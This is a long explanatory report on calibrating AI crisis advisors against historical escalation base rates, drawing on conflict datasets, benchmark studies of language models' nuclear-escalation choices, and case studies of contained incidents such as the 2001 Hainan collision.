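# Calibrating AI crisis advisors against how often incidents escalate

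## AI advisors in a crisis, and why false alarms are likely

An AI crisis advisor is a system that forecasts how an international incident will develop or recommends a response, while a human makes the decision. The incident might be an exchange of fire across a border, a collision between warships, or a drone that strays over a neighbour's air base. Officials want to know whether it will escalate, meaning move to a named higher level of force within a stated time, such as from a border clash to war within 90 days. Most incidents do not escalate. A dangerous event that ends below the named level is called a contained incident.

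Most of the recent concern is about large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and answer in text. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper, Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe the kind of request they expect, in which a staff officer at US European Command gives the model data on recent Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter an attack. The officer could just as easily ask how likely an attack is.

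An AI crisis advisor is likely to raise too many alarms for two reasons. First, wargames, strategic writing and conflict news dwell on crises that went wrong, so a model trained on them may overestimate the risk of escalation. Second, because war is rare, even a fairly good warning system without this bias will be wrong most of the times it warns. Failing to warn before a war is just as serious an error, and a crude correction for false alarms would make it more common.

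### A forecast, a recommendation and a move in a game

"There is a 6% chance that this clash becomes a war within 90 days" is a forecast that anyone can check after 90 days, because it specifies an outcome and a date. Checking a single forecast proves little, since events with a 6% chance do sometimes happen, but a few hundred forecasts make a record that people can compare with what happened.

A recommendation such as "Reinforce the border and open a private channel" contains implicit forecasts about what the other side will do if the state reinforces and what it will do otherwise. It also includes a judgement about how much risk the stakes justify, which no later event can show to be true or false. If the state reinforces and no war comes, nobody learns what would have happened had it held back. An alarming recommendation can also be consistent with a reassuring forecast, since it may still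 be right to send diplomats' families home when the chance of war is only 2%.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington and the company Scale AI, measured how consistently eight language models advised states. The researchers gave the models 151 expert-written scenarios and asked which of a short list of actions a state should take. They supplied no correct answers, partly because experts disagree so starkly. Each model answered each question five times, with the options in a fresh random order. The researchers also changed which state the model was advising and, in the escalation scenarios, added sentences that raised the pressure. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts. For 24% of prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat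 or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The models ran at a setting that leaves some randomness in their output, so a user with a stricter setting might see fewer reversals. An officer who asks only once would not see that the answer can change.

Consistency is a minimum requirement for an AI advisor. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often, though in under 2% of its answers. People who can judge the reasons behind a recommendation should review it, and the model should be tested to see whether it gives the same answer when asked again later.

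When a model plays a state in a wargame and orders a blockade, the order depends on the goals, available actions and deadlines that the designers wrote. Changing the instructions changes the move but not the real-world risk. Elbaum and Panter lowered the average escalation score in one such game by 57% by adding fewer than fifty words. Counting moves over many games does not turn them into probabilities either. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports two exercises from 2023 in which 29 experienced national security professionals faced a rival whose moves were scripted in advance to escalate each round. This design is a sensible way to observe how people respond under pressure, but it cannot measure how often crises escalate that far, because the script guaranteed that they would.

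If 30 of 100 simulated runs of a crisis end in nuclear use, that is a finding about one model and one scenario, not evidence that the chance of nuclear use is 30%. The temptation to treat such results as forecasts is stronger with software, which can play the same crisis hundreds of times and produce a distribution of endings. Leo Keay, who runs simulations of a US–China war over Taiwan, writes in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, "The goal is not prediction. It is exploration." The 30 runs may still be useful if they expose a path to war that planners had overlooked.

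Only the forecast, then, can be calibrated directly, by setting stated probabilities against what happened.

### Who uses such tools, and what governments have promised

The United States has published the most about its plans. In January 2026 the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, issued three memoranda setting out what a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), calls an "AI-first" agenda. The department's release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, lists seven lead projects. Among them, Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Ender's Foundry is for simulation. Project Grant is meant to move deterrence towards what the release opaquely calls "dynamic pressure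 with interpretable results". GenAI.mil gives the whole department access to commercial models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* also promises advanced simulation and "intelligent decision-support tools".

The release describes no system designed to estimate the probability of war. GenAI.mil may matter more here than the projects with warlike names, because any officer could ask its general-purpose model for such an estimate. Elbaum and Panter wrote in July 2025 that the US government was already using language models to plan for scenarios and suggest courses of action. Jensen and colleagues cite a March 2026 *Washington Post* report whose headline described Anthropic's model Claude as "central" to the US campaign in Iran.

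The State Department adopted a data and AI strategy in September 2025. According to the trade publication CDO Magazine, it includes a chatbot, StateChat, and AI agents for administrative work and "crisis response". ExecutiveGov, another trade outlet, describes the latter as "emergency responses", which sounds more like evacuations than forecasts of whether two armies will fight. An older department tool is closer to forecasting conflict. Devex's *New data platform allows real-time conflict analysis at US State Department* describes a platform that combines conflict data officials once had to collect from intelligence agencies, academics and think tanks. Harvard's Belfer Center (2025) has urged the department to add "predictive dashboards", while warning that AI will shorten reaction times. Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) reported that Britain is working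 on AI to plan negotiation scenarios. In the same piece, Benjamin Jensen, who directs the CSIS laboratory behind the nuclear benchmark, said that using AI in foreign-policy decisions was still in its infancy.

Governments have said far more about who makes nuclear decisions than about who advises on them. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. It has none from Israel or North Korea. The wording of the statements varies. India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control". Russia says that human judgement plays a decisive role, but it opposes writing the phrase "meaningful human control" into international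 agreements, arguing that international law does not define it. The United States' position, which the Trump administration repeated in May 2026, is to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

The word "informing" applies to an advisor, but it does not settle much, because a staff officer who copies a model's estimate into a briefing is a human in the loop. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds little clarity on what states mean by "human control" or its variants. Wan, a SIPRI researcher, argues more broadly in Global Issues' *Nuclear Disarmament Conversations Cannot Lose Traction* (2025) that human control is an essential principle but does not address the other ways AI can alter the setting in which leaders make nuclear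 decisions.

The nuclear-armed states have also resisted letting others set the rule for them. Resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. The committee vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained. A companion text on military AI in general, which proposed little more than informal talks in Geneva, received 167 votes in favour and 5 against, according to a United Nations release. The United States and Russia were among the five.

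Talks between Washington and Beijing have moved a little further. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to a Reuters story on AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how this will work. Lederer's *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (2026) reports that on 4 December, at a conference boycotted by all nine nuclear-armed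 states, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on those states to keep their arsenals under human control.

Using an AI crisis advisor would not break any of these pledges, because a president who orders a strike based on the advisor's bad estimate has still given the order in person.

### What a warning is worth when war is rare

Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 incidents escalate. The base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the outcome occurred, is 5%. An AI advisor assesses each incident as it begins and either warns of escalation or does not. It warns in 90% of the incidents that later escalate and in 20% of those that do not.

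| Illustrative figures | Escalated | Contained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor warned | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Advisor did not warn | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The advisor warns about 45 of the 50 incidents that escalate (90%) and 190 of the 950 that are contained (20%). Because contained incidents are so much more common, only 45 of its 235 warnings, or 19%, are right. For half of its warnings to be right with the same 45 correct warnings, it could raise only 45 false alarms, which means warning in fewer than 5% of contained incidents instead of 20%.

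This advisor has discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to cases that escalate than to those that do not. The chance of escalation is 5% overall, 19% after a warning, and about 0.7% (5 in 765) when there is no warning. An official who ignored the system because four in five warnings are false would lose useful information.

An advisor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen, so that events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. This advisor's calibration depends on the probability it attaches to each warning. If it gives a 90% chance of escalation with every warning, it is badly calibrated, because only 19% of those incidents escalate. If it gives 19% with a warning and under 1% without one, it is well calibrated, even though it sorts the incidents the same way. A system that gave every incident a 5% chance would also be calibrated, because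 5% of incidents escalate overall, but it would be useless for distinguishing riskier incidents from safer ones.

The base rate also affects how reliable an advisor's warnings look in a test. An examiner who wants plenty of wars to test on might choose 1,000 historical cases, half of which became wars. The same system would warn correctly 450 times and falsely 100 times, so 82% of its warnings would be right. A ministry that bought the system because of that figure would be surprised to find that only 19% of its warnings were right in actual use, even though the system had not changed.

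CSIS argued in the report on its 2023 games that AI would err in the other direction. It reasoned that algorithms learn from patterns in past data, where wars and even militarized crises are rare, so an algorithm would treat them as rare unless a human intervened. This seems right for a statistical system trained on thousands of surveillance flights, nearly all of them uneventful, and the danger there is a missed war. The argument is less convincing for a language model, because it learns from what people chose to write down, and few people write about uneventful flights. CSIS itself said that its claim depended on the training data. How far the written record skews actual forecasts has to be measured.

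### What each error costs

A government that believes war is coming may mobilize, disperse its bombers, or strike first. Any of these can bring about the war that the advisor wrongly predicted, and the false alarm will then look like a correct warning. Milder precautions carry some of the same risk. In the CSIS games, players strongly believed that more surveillance aircraft and sensors near the crisis were essential, but they recognized that the rival's AI-assisted warning system might be unable to tell a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. The added surveillance would then trigger a false alarm on the other side. False alarms can also lead officials to ignore real threats. If four warnings in five come to nothing, officials may discount the one that is correct.

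If an advisor misses a coming war, the state's forces stay in barracks and its civilians stay in the path of the attack. The state also loses the days in which it might have deterred the attacker or struck a bargain. The example contains 190 false alarms and only 5 misses, or 38 false alarms for each miss, but the misses may still do more harm in total. If a missed war does a hundred times the harm of an average false alarm, the five misses account for most of the harm. A state can tolerate many false alarms if a warning prompts a telephone call to the other capital, but very few if it prompts mobilization. Setting the level at which an advisor should warn therefore partly involves weighing the harm from misses against the harm from false alarms, which a government has to do however accurate the advisor is.

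The first step in calibrating an advisor is to count past disputes and crises and work out what share of them ended in war. Researchers then need to study the contained incidents, because those are the cases an over-alarmed advisor gets wrong. Next, they can test the advisor in wargames and forecasting exercises and look for the source of any bias towards escalation. They then correct its probabilities and score the corrected forecasts on incidents whose outcomes the model could not already have known. The last step is to decide whether to use the advisor, when it may warn, and who checks its warnings.

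## How often disputes and crises end in war

*Summary Statistics of the Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Data Set* (Gibler and Miller, 2023) counts 1,881 confrontations between 1816 and 2014 in which states threatened, displayed or used military force against one another. More than two-thirds caused no soldier deaths, and about one in twenty caused 1,000 or more. For an official who knows only that a confrontation has begun, one in twenty is a sensible first guess at the chance that it will kill that many.

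The share of past cases that ended in war is only a first guess, because it depends on which cases researchers recorded and what they counted as one case. Using the same events, Gibler and Miller find a share of about 5% when they count confrontations and 24% when they count pairs of states year by year. Another large project includes only cases in which leaders already feared a fight. Anyone who builds an advisor on such data needs to know which of these rates it reflects.

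### What each dataset admits

The Correlates of War Project maintains the Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) data. According to the project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, the data include a dispute when one state threatens, displays or uses force and explicitly directs it at another state's government, officials, forces, property or territory. A five-point scale ranks each dispute by the most hostile action any state took: no military action, a threat, a display of force, a use of force, or war. *What is War?*, a chapter of an online course on conflict data, gives the project's usual threshold for war as 1,000 battle deaths in sustained combat between organized forces. A dispute can be ranked as a war even if no single incident in it was one, because repeated smaller uses of force can add up to a war.

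Douglas Gibler and Steven Miller built the Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) data as a corrected replacement for MID. In *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook* (2023), they count a confrontation whenever one state threatens another with force, makes a show of force against it or attacks it, which is close to the MID rule. Unlike MID, they don't define when a confrontation becomes a war. They give low and high estimates of military deaths for each confrontation and let researchers choose a death toll or type of action as the threshold. The highest level on their scale is a "war battle", which 102 confrontations reached. Between 79 and 99 confrontations had more than 1,000 military deaths, the usual threshold for war, so at least three of those with a war battle fell short of it. A formal declaration of war ranks one level below a war battle, as a use of force, because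 a state can declare war and then do nothing.

The International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project defines crises by what leaders believed. *Near crises in world politics* (Iakhnis and James, 2019) lists the project's three conditions: a state's top leaders must see a threat to basic values, believe they have limited time to respond, and think military hostilities have become more likely. An international crisis begins when at least one state meets all three and ends when no state does. ICB rates the violence in each crisis on a scale whose top value, 4, means full-scale war. Version 16 of the project's data, released in 2025, covers 512 crises and 1,131 instances of a state in crisis.

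| Data | Years | Cases | How the cases ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| MID 5.0 | 1816–2014 | 2,436 disputes | In a corrected edition, war in nearly 25% of disputes in the worst decade and in far fewer in many others |
| MIC 1.0, by confrontation | 1816–2014 | 1,881 confrontations | Threat only 3%, display of force 31%, use of force 60%, battle 5%; no military deaths 69%, 1 to 999 deaths 25–27%, 1,000 or more 4–5% |
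| MIC 1.0, by pair and year | 1816–2014 | 6,541 entries with military action | Threat only 4%, display 28%, use of force 45%, battle 24% |
| ICB 16 | 1918–2021 | 512 crises | For a typical crisis up to 2015, an estimated 4% chance of full-scale war, or 8% in the Middle East |
| Near Crisis 1 | 1918–2015 | 86 near crises | No full-scale wars, by definition |

The MID total is the number of rows in the dispute file, as given in R Documentation's *cow_mid_disps*, a guide to a software version of the data. The MID and ICB entries in the last column are weaker than the MIC ones because the MID range comes from a chart in *Uncertainty*, another chapter of the same online course, and the ICB figures are predictions from a statistical model. A team that wants the observed shares can calculate them from the files both projects publish, using hostility level 5 in MID and violence level 4 in ICB.

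In 464 of the MIC confrontations, a quarter of the total, the most serious action was a "clash", which Gibler and Miller define as fighting in which nobody could establish who started it. They had archives and decades of hindsight. An advisor working from the first hours of reporting will often have to forecast without knowing who fired first, so it should be modest about its forecasts.

### How the odds change as soldiers die

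The death estimates can be used to calculate what share of the confrontations that passed one, 25 or 250 deaths went on to reach 1,000. This is more useful in a crisis than the overall rate. A confrontation that ends with 5,000 dead must have passed all three marks, so it counts in the calculation for each.

| Military deaths so far | Went on to 1,000, low estimates | Went on to 1,000, high estimates |
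|---|---|---|
| Any number, including none | 79 of 1,881 (4%) | 99 of 1,881 (5%) |
| At least 1 | 79 of 578 (14%) | 99 of 578 (17%) |
| More than 25 | 79 of 238 (33%) | 99 of 310 (32%) |
| More than 100 | 79 of 149 (53%) | 99 of 212 (47%) |
| More than 250 | 79 of 122 (65%) | 99 of 151 (66%) |

The first death roughly triples the chance of war, and once more than 25 soldiers have died, the chance is about one in three. An estimate of 15% is therefore close to the historical record after a fatal exchange of fire, but probably far too high after a verbal threat. An advisor that has learned that war is rare and still gives 5% after a hundred soldiers have died makes an equally bad error, understating the danger about tenfold.

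These shares cover the whole life of a confrontation, which can last years, so a forecast for the next 90 days should usually start lower. Some wars also escalate too quickly for anyone to revise a forecast. A war that opens with a full invasion may pass every threshold in the table within a day or two.

### Why the same history gives different rates

The 24% comes from counting by pair and year. In *Summary Statistics of the Militarized Interstate Confrontation Truly Dyadic, Dyad-Year (MIC-TDD) Data* (2023), Gibler and Miller give each pair of opponents two entries for every year of a confrontation, one for what the first state did to the second and one for the reverse. A single confrontation produces two entries if it is a border scuffle between two states that ends within a month, but can produce 120 if it is a war in which five states fight three others for four years (five times three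 pairs, two directions, four years). Of 8,412 entries, 1,871 record no military action by the state in question, and 1,538 of the remaining 6,541, or 24%, reach a battle.

Both figures are correct. The 24% measures how often one state's military action against another in a given year reached the level of a battle. Someone asking whether a new incident will turn into a war needs the confrontation count instead. An advisor trained on the yearly entries without adjustment would start from a rate more than four times too high.

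Confrontations can also be too coarse a unit. Gibler and Miller treat the conflict between Lebanon and Israel from 1993 to 2014 as one confrontation, and they record 119 events between the two states in 1996 and 144 in 1997. A ministry that consulted its advisor after each event would have asked for 263 forecasts in those two years, all about one confrontation. The chance that any particular shelling starts a war must be far smaller than the chance that a 21-year confrontation contains one.

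ICB's figures reflect a different kind of selection. The dataset includes a case only if leaders thought fighting had become more likely, so it omits every incident they dismissed. *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2003) also includes crises that begin during a war, when the military balance turns against a state. A war share that included those crises would partly measure wars that no forecast could have prevented.

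Iakhnis and James used 470 ICB crises to fit a logit model, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from several factors. The factors were region, the distance between the states, any history of conflict between them, whether a violent act set the crisis off, the number of states involved and how different they were. With the other factors at their average or most common values, the estimated chance of full-scale war is 3.9% outside the Middle East and 8.1% inside it.

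Those are chances for a typical crisis. The share of all crises that became wars is probably higher, because a few very dangerous crises raise the average more than they raise the risk for a typical one. Suppose half of all crises carried a 1% risk of war and the other half a 14% risk. The average risk would be 7.5%, but a crisis halfway between the two groups on the model's log-odds scale would have a 3.9% risk. Iakhnis and James also call their results illustrative and say they did not test how much other modelling choices would change them.

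Selection can mislead an advisor about causes as well as rates. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024), a study of 300 crises between 1963 and 2019 for US Strategic Command, points out that once a crisis exists, the defender has already failed to deter a challenge. The challenger could see the defender's army and alliances beforehand and went ahead anyway. Challengers whom that strength would have deterred mostly never started a crisis, so they are not in the data. A model that learns only from crises may conclude that strong armies and firm alliances do little to prevent escalation, when their main effect was to keep other crises from happening.

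Hewitt and Wilkenfeld, in a 1999 study that the ICB project cites, found 109 crises between 1918 and 1994 in which only one side thought it was in a crisis. States behaved differently in these than in crises that both sides recognized. A government consulting an advisor knows that it sees a crisis itself, but it may not know for weeks whether the other government does too.

Most of this data records how a whole crisis turned out, but an advisor gets its questions while the crisis is still under way. *Introducing ICBe* (2024) describes a dataset that splits ICB's written crisis histories into individual events, recording who did what to whom, when and how. A researcher can use it to find all the crises in which one side had mobilized by the third day and see what happened next. The dataset still covers only the crises that ICB included.

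### Errors in the dispute data

Gibler, Miller and Erin Little spent years checking the MID disputes against historical sources. Their first published analysis, in 2016, proposed dropping 251 disputes. A later edition, described in Miller's *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, raised the number to 373, almost 15% of the data, and made major changes to another 34%. Some of the 373 contained no military incident that fitted the project's rules, and others were parts of a larger dispute already in the data. The team could find no source for 19 of the 373.

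MID counts some incidents from the world wars twice. For example, it has a dispute between Germany and Belgium that runs from November 1939 to the German invasion of May 1940, but it also lists Belgium as a participant in the Second World War from August 1939. Another entry is a two-day dispute between Germany and Luxembourg that ends with the occupation. In the MIC data, Gibler and Miller merged these and several similar disputes into one confrontation. They kept others separate, including the Soviet takeovers of the Baltic states, because the parties to those disputes were not fighting alongside either side in the main war.

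Diplomatic protests are another source of doubtful cases. If a navy seizes a foreign fishing boat, MID counts a dispute between the two states only if the boat's government protests. This rule has an odd effect on a base rate, because two identical seizures count differently depending on whether a government protested. In *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation Dataset, 1816-2014* (2024), Gibler and Miller move such cases, along with attacks on merchant shipping and on rebels, into a separate dataset because the force was aimed at private people and not at another state. The same article reports 108 conflicts that the earlier data had missed.

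Death counts were often missing because MID sorted disputes into bands, starting with 1 to 25 deaths and 26 to 100. If the sources suggested between 20 and 30 deaths, the coder could not choose a band and entered the figure as missing. Discarding every dispute with a missing count therefore excludes some in which people certainly died, which makes disputes look less deadly than they were. MIC avoids this problem by recording the uncertainty as a low and a high estimate.

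These errors push the war rate in both directions. If 100 of 2,500 disputes were wars, the rate would be 4.0%; dropping 373 disputes that were not wars would raise it to 4.7%. Merging the extra entries for the world wars lowers it. An advisor's starting estimate would still be usable if it were off by a percentage point. The errors do more harm when someone uses the data to learn *which* disputes escalate, because the cases that matter most may have the wrong participants, dates or deaths recorded. Gibler and Miller count at least 2,588 errors in the dispute file and advise against using MID for the years before 2002, even as a cross-check on their own data. They are also promoting a competing dataset. The Correlates of War Project distributes a response to the criticism with its data and has corrected many individual disputes over the years.

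A change in research method also makes it harder to study how incidents end peacefully. For disputes from 2002 to 2010, the project searched news stories for signs that a dispute had started but not for settlements, according to the MIC codebook. Coders then recorded victories a quarter as often as in earlier versions, one side yielding a tenth as often, and stalemates one and a half times as often. A model trained on those labels would treat the change in method as states becoming more stubborn after 2001.

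### The incidents that nobody counted

The share of recorded disputes and crises that end in war is too high as an estimate for all dangerous incidents, because contained incidents are missing from the records far more often than wars are. A radar operator who decides that a blip is a flock of geese may leave no record, and neither may two captains who pass too close and agree not to report it. Governments keep some dangerous episodes secret for decades, and air forces treat most intercepts of foreign aircraft as routine.

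No one can say how far the recorded rate overstates the true one, because the number of unrecorded incidents is unknown. If nine incidents went unrecorded for every MIC confrontation and none of them led to war, the true rate would be about 0.5% instead of 5%. If ninety-nine went unrecorded, it would be about 0.05%. These lower rates would suit an advisor that screens every intercept, but one that officials consult only after shots have been fired should start from a rate much closer to the recorded one, or above it.

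Iakhnis and James built the Near Crisis dataset to fill part of this gap. A near crisis meets the first two ICB conditions, a threat to basic values and limited time to respond, but leaders do not think that fighting has become more likely. For each month from December 1918 to the end of 2015, two researchers searched the news separately for candidates, and the team then checked the promising ones against academic histories. About half of the candidates were rejected at the first stage. Roughly a quarter of the rest were included directly, and an outside expert decided most of the few that remained in doubt. These rough percentages imply that about one candidate in six was included, so the final 86 cases came from roughly 500 candidates.

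The 86 near crises range from the Soviet Union's shooting-down of a Korean airliner in 1983 and the collision of American and Chinese aircraft near Hainan in 2001 to a dispute over footwear between Brazil and Argentina. Violent acts set off 22% of near crises, compared with 46% of full crises, which gives an advisor some evidence about what separates the two. The paper's evidence on distance is unusable as it stands. The text puts the share of full crises between neighbours at a surprisingly low 20%, but the counts printed beside the percentages are 321 of 470, or 68%, so two rows seem to have been swapped.

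Adding near crises lowers the base rate only slightly. If 50 of the 470 crises had become wars, the rate would be 10.6%, and including the 86 near crises would lower it to 9.0%. The near-crisis dataset leaves out near crises that grew into full ones, and Iakhnis and James warn that they have probably missed other cases, especially in the early decades and in Africa, where press coverage was thin. Neither count includes incidents that frightened a general but never reached the top leadership, however close they came to disaster.

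### Whether rates from 1816 still apply

The share of disputes that end in war has varied widely over two centuries. *Uncertainty*, which uses the corrected MID data, finds that nearly a quarter of disputes reached war in the most warlike decade, and a much lower share did in many others. Figures for single decades are noisy, especially for early decades with few recorded disputes. If a decade has 20 disputes, for example, five wars bring the share to a quarter.

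Comparing two longer periods gives a steadier result. Half of the MIC confrontations began in 1974 or later, which puts about 940 on each side of that year. The Correlates of War list has 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003, with 57 before 1946 and 38 from 1946 onwards. The 57 earlier wars alone mean that at least about 6% of confrontations before 1974 became wars. The share for the later half is at most about 4%, even if it includes all 38 wars since 1946, and several of those, including Korea, Vietnam and several Arab–Israeli wars, had begun by 1973. The two lists do not match case by case, so the bounds are rough, but the gap between the periods is probably real.

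It is harder to say why the share of confrontations ending in war fell. States may have become better at containing them, or newspapers and historians may have recorded more of the small ones in recent decades, which would lower the share even if states behaved no differently. The number of states also grew, and with it the number of pairs that could quarrel over a fishing ground or a border fence. The cause matters less for a forecast than for a theory of peace, because an advisor learns of new incidents through current reporting. A rate from recent decades is therefore the better match, and for a new confrontation that rate is a few per cent.

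The MID and MIC data end in 2014 and the ICB data in 2021, so none of them covers Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, twice as many as in 2024 and more than in any other year since 1946. PRIO includes conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths in a year, so many of the eight may have had far fewer than 1,000, and it has no matching count of confrontations without deaths. Its count therefore cannot show that a given incident has become more likely to escalate. The increase is still a good reason not to let an advisor treat the low average from 1974 to 2014 as fixed.

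The record is too thin to give a usable rate at which disputes between nuclear-armed states end in war. Gibler and Miller's yearly data has 62 entries for India and Pakistan, 61 for the United States and Russia, 51 for the United States and China, and 47 for Russia and China, counting each confrontation once for every year it lasted. Many of those entries date from before both states had nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese total includes the Korean War, which ended eleven years before China's first nuclear test. Very few wars have been fought between two states that already had nuclear weapons, and the usual example is the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999.

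A single war between nuclear powers is too little evidence for a precise estimate of how often their confrontations escalate. Suppose that nuclear-armed pairs had been through 100 confrontations and one became a war. The observed rate would be 1%, with a standard 95% confidence interval from about 0.03% to 5.4%. Nuclear weapons might have made war far less likely, or these pairs might be about as likely to fight as any others and have been lucky. The interval also assumes 100 independent cases, but the real ones come from a few rivalries in which each confrontation affects the next. Any precise figure an advisor gives for war between nuclear powers must therefore rest mostly on theory or on evidence from other kinds of states, and it ought to come with a wide range.

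### Once fighting has begun

Once a war has started, the relevant question is whether it will get worse, and the confrontation data is of little help in answering it. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) divides each year's battle deaths in a conflict by the previous year's, so a ratio of 2 means that deaths doubled. For conflicts between 1946 and 2008, it has 1,415 such ratios from civil wars but only 97 from wars between states.

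Fighting was as likely to intensify from one year to the next as to subside. With each further year of war, deaths had about a 10% chance of roughly doubling and about a 1% chance of rising at least tenfold. The recorded number of deaths in civil wars did not change in 44% of cases, but much of that is because some sources gave only a total for several years, which the data's compilers divided evenly among them. These results count against the common theory that wars should wind down as each side learns how strong the other is.

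Very large civil wars tended to subside, but Clauset and colleagues found no such tendency in large wars between states. They suggest that governments can keep raising taxes, conscripting soldiers and bringing in allies, whereas rebels run out of people. This is plausible, but the evidence for interstate wars is thin. Their 22 interstate conflicts were too few to model directly, so they took the pattern of escalation and de-escalation from civil wars, removed the tendency of large ones to subside, and multiplied the starting death tolls by 20. The simulated wars were close in size to the 95 real ones, and closer still when the intensity of the fighting could change twice a year. This match shows that the mechanism could have produced the historical pattern, but other mechanisms might have done so too. The version published in *Science Advances* in August 2026 keeps the central claim that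 wars become large mainly by escalating, rather than by starting large or lasting long.

The median interstate war since 1823 killed about 7,900 soldiers, while the Second World War killed more than 16 million by the same count. In the MIC data, one confrontation out of 1,881 accounts for about half of all military deaths. An estimate of the harm from a missed warning will therefore leave out most of that harm if it is based on the typical war, because a few wars that kept growing caused so much of it.

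An official cannot use the yearly figures to predict the next 90 days of a war. Dividing the 10% by four would assume that the risk is spread evenly over the year, but the opening weeks of a war may be much more volatile than the months that follow. In 1914, most of Europe's great powers were at war less than six weeks after the assassination in Sarajevo, and yearly data would record all of those events as a single year.

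## Incidents that looked dangerous and stayed contained

Officials consult a crisis advisor within hours of an incident, but data with one entry per year or per confrontation cannot show what was known at that point. Four incidents since 2001 show this better, and none became a war within 90 days. In each, the armed forces of two states collided or one side fired, at least one of the states had nuclear weapons, and someone following the news could have reasonably argued that war was coming.

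### The collision near Hainan, 2001

At 9:07 a.m. on 1 April 2001, a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese F-8 fighter collided about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter crashed, killing its pilot, Wang Wei. The EP-3 fell at least 5,000 feet before its crew regained control and landed without clearance at a Chinese naval airfield at 9:33. China detained the 24 people aboard and announced nothing for about 13 hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001).

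There were many reasons to expect the crisis to escalate. Washington had formally protested about dangerous interceptions in December, and a video from January showed the same fighter within 20 feet of a US plane. American bombs had hit China's embassy in Belgrade two years earlier. Each government blamed the other's pilot, and on 3 April President Jiang Zemin demanded that the United States accept full responsibility and stop its reconnaissance flights along the coast. The Americans also struggled to reach Chinese officials. In ADST's oral history *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), the State Department official Darryl Johnson recalls that the US ambassador asked for a meeting as soon as he heard the news, but nobody received him until 7 p.m. Johnson later heard that most of China's senior leaders had been out of town planting trees.

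Secretary of State Colin Powell insisted from the start on calling the collision an "accident", which implied that China had not attacked anyone. On 4 April he expressed regret in public and wrote privately to a Chinese vice premier, which the Congressional Research Service treats as the apparent turning point. Johnson met a senior Chinese diplomat in Washington without note-takers and argued that a settlement within a week could be presented as a success. On 11 April the ambassador delivered a letter that the two sides had negotiated line by line. It said the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the plane's entry into Chinese airspace without verbal clearance, but it admitted no fault for the collision. This gave China a signed text that sounded like an apology, although President Bush had not apologized. The crew flew home the next day.

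On 2 April, the second day of the incident, the private intelligence company Stratfor noted the pattern of riskier interceptions but still expected the two governments to look for a diplomatic solution (*Over the South China Sea, Increasingly Close Encounters*, 2001).

### A Russian bomber on the Turkish border, 2015

On the morning of 24 November 2015, Turkish F-16s shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber near the Syrian border. Turkey told the United Nations in a letter, printed in Daily Sabah's *UN chief expresses concern over Russian jet downing* (2015), that two unidentified planes had ignored ten warnings in five minutes and then crossed Turkish territory for 17 seconds. Russia denied that they had entered Turkey, and President Putin called the attack a "stab in the back", according to DW's *Russia responds to Turkish 'stab in the back'* (2015). Even the basic facts deserved caution, because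 Turkey gave the length of the crossing as 1.15 miles, which implies a speed of about 240 miles an hour, strikingly slow for a jet bomber.

This incident was more alarming than Hainan because a NATO member had deliberately fired on a Russian aircraft. Syrian rebels killed one of the two airmen, and a Russian marine died in the rescue attempt. A repeat also looked likely. According to the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Downing of the Aircraft Which Has Violated the Turkish Airspace* (2015), Turkey had told Russia in October that Turkish pilots had standing orders to shoot down any military aircraft that violated Turkey's airspace from Syria, and Russia had no intention of ending its air campaign in Syria.

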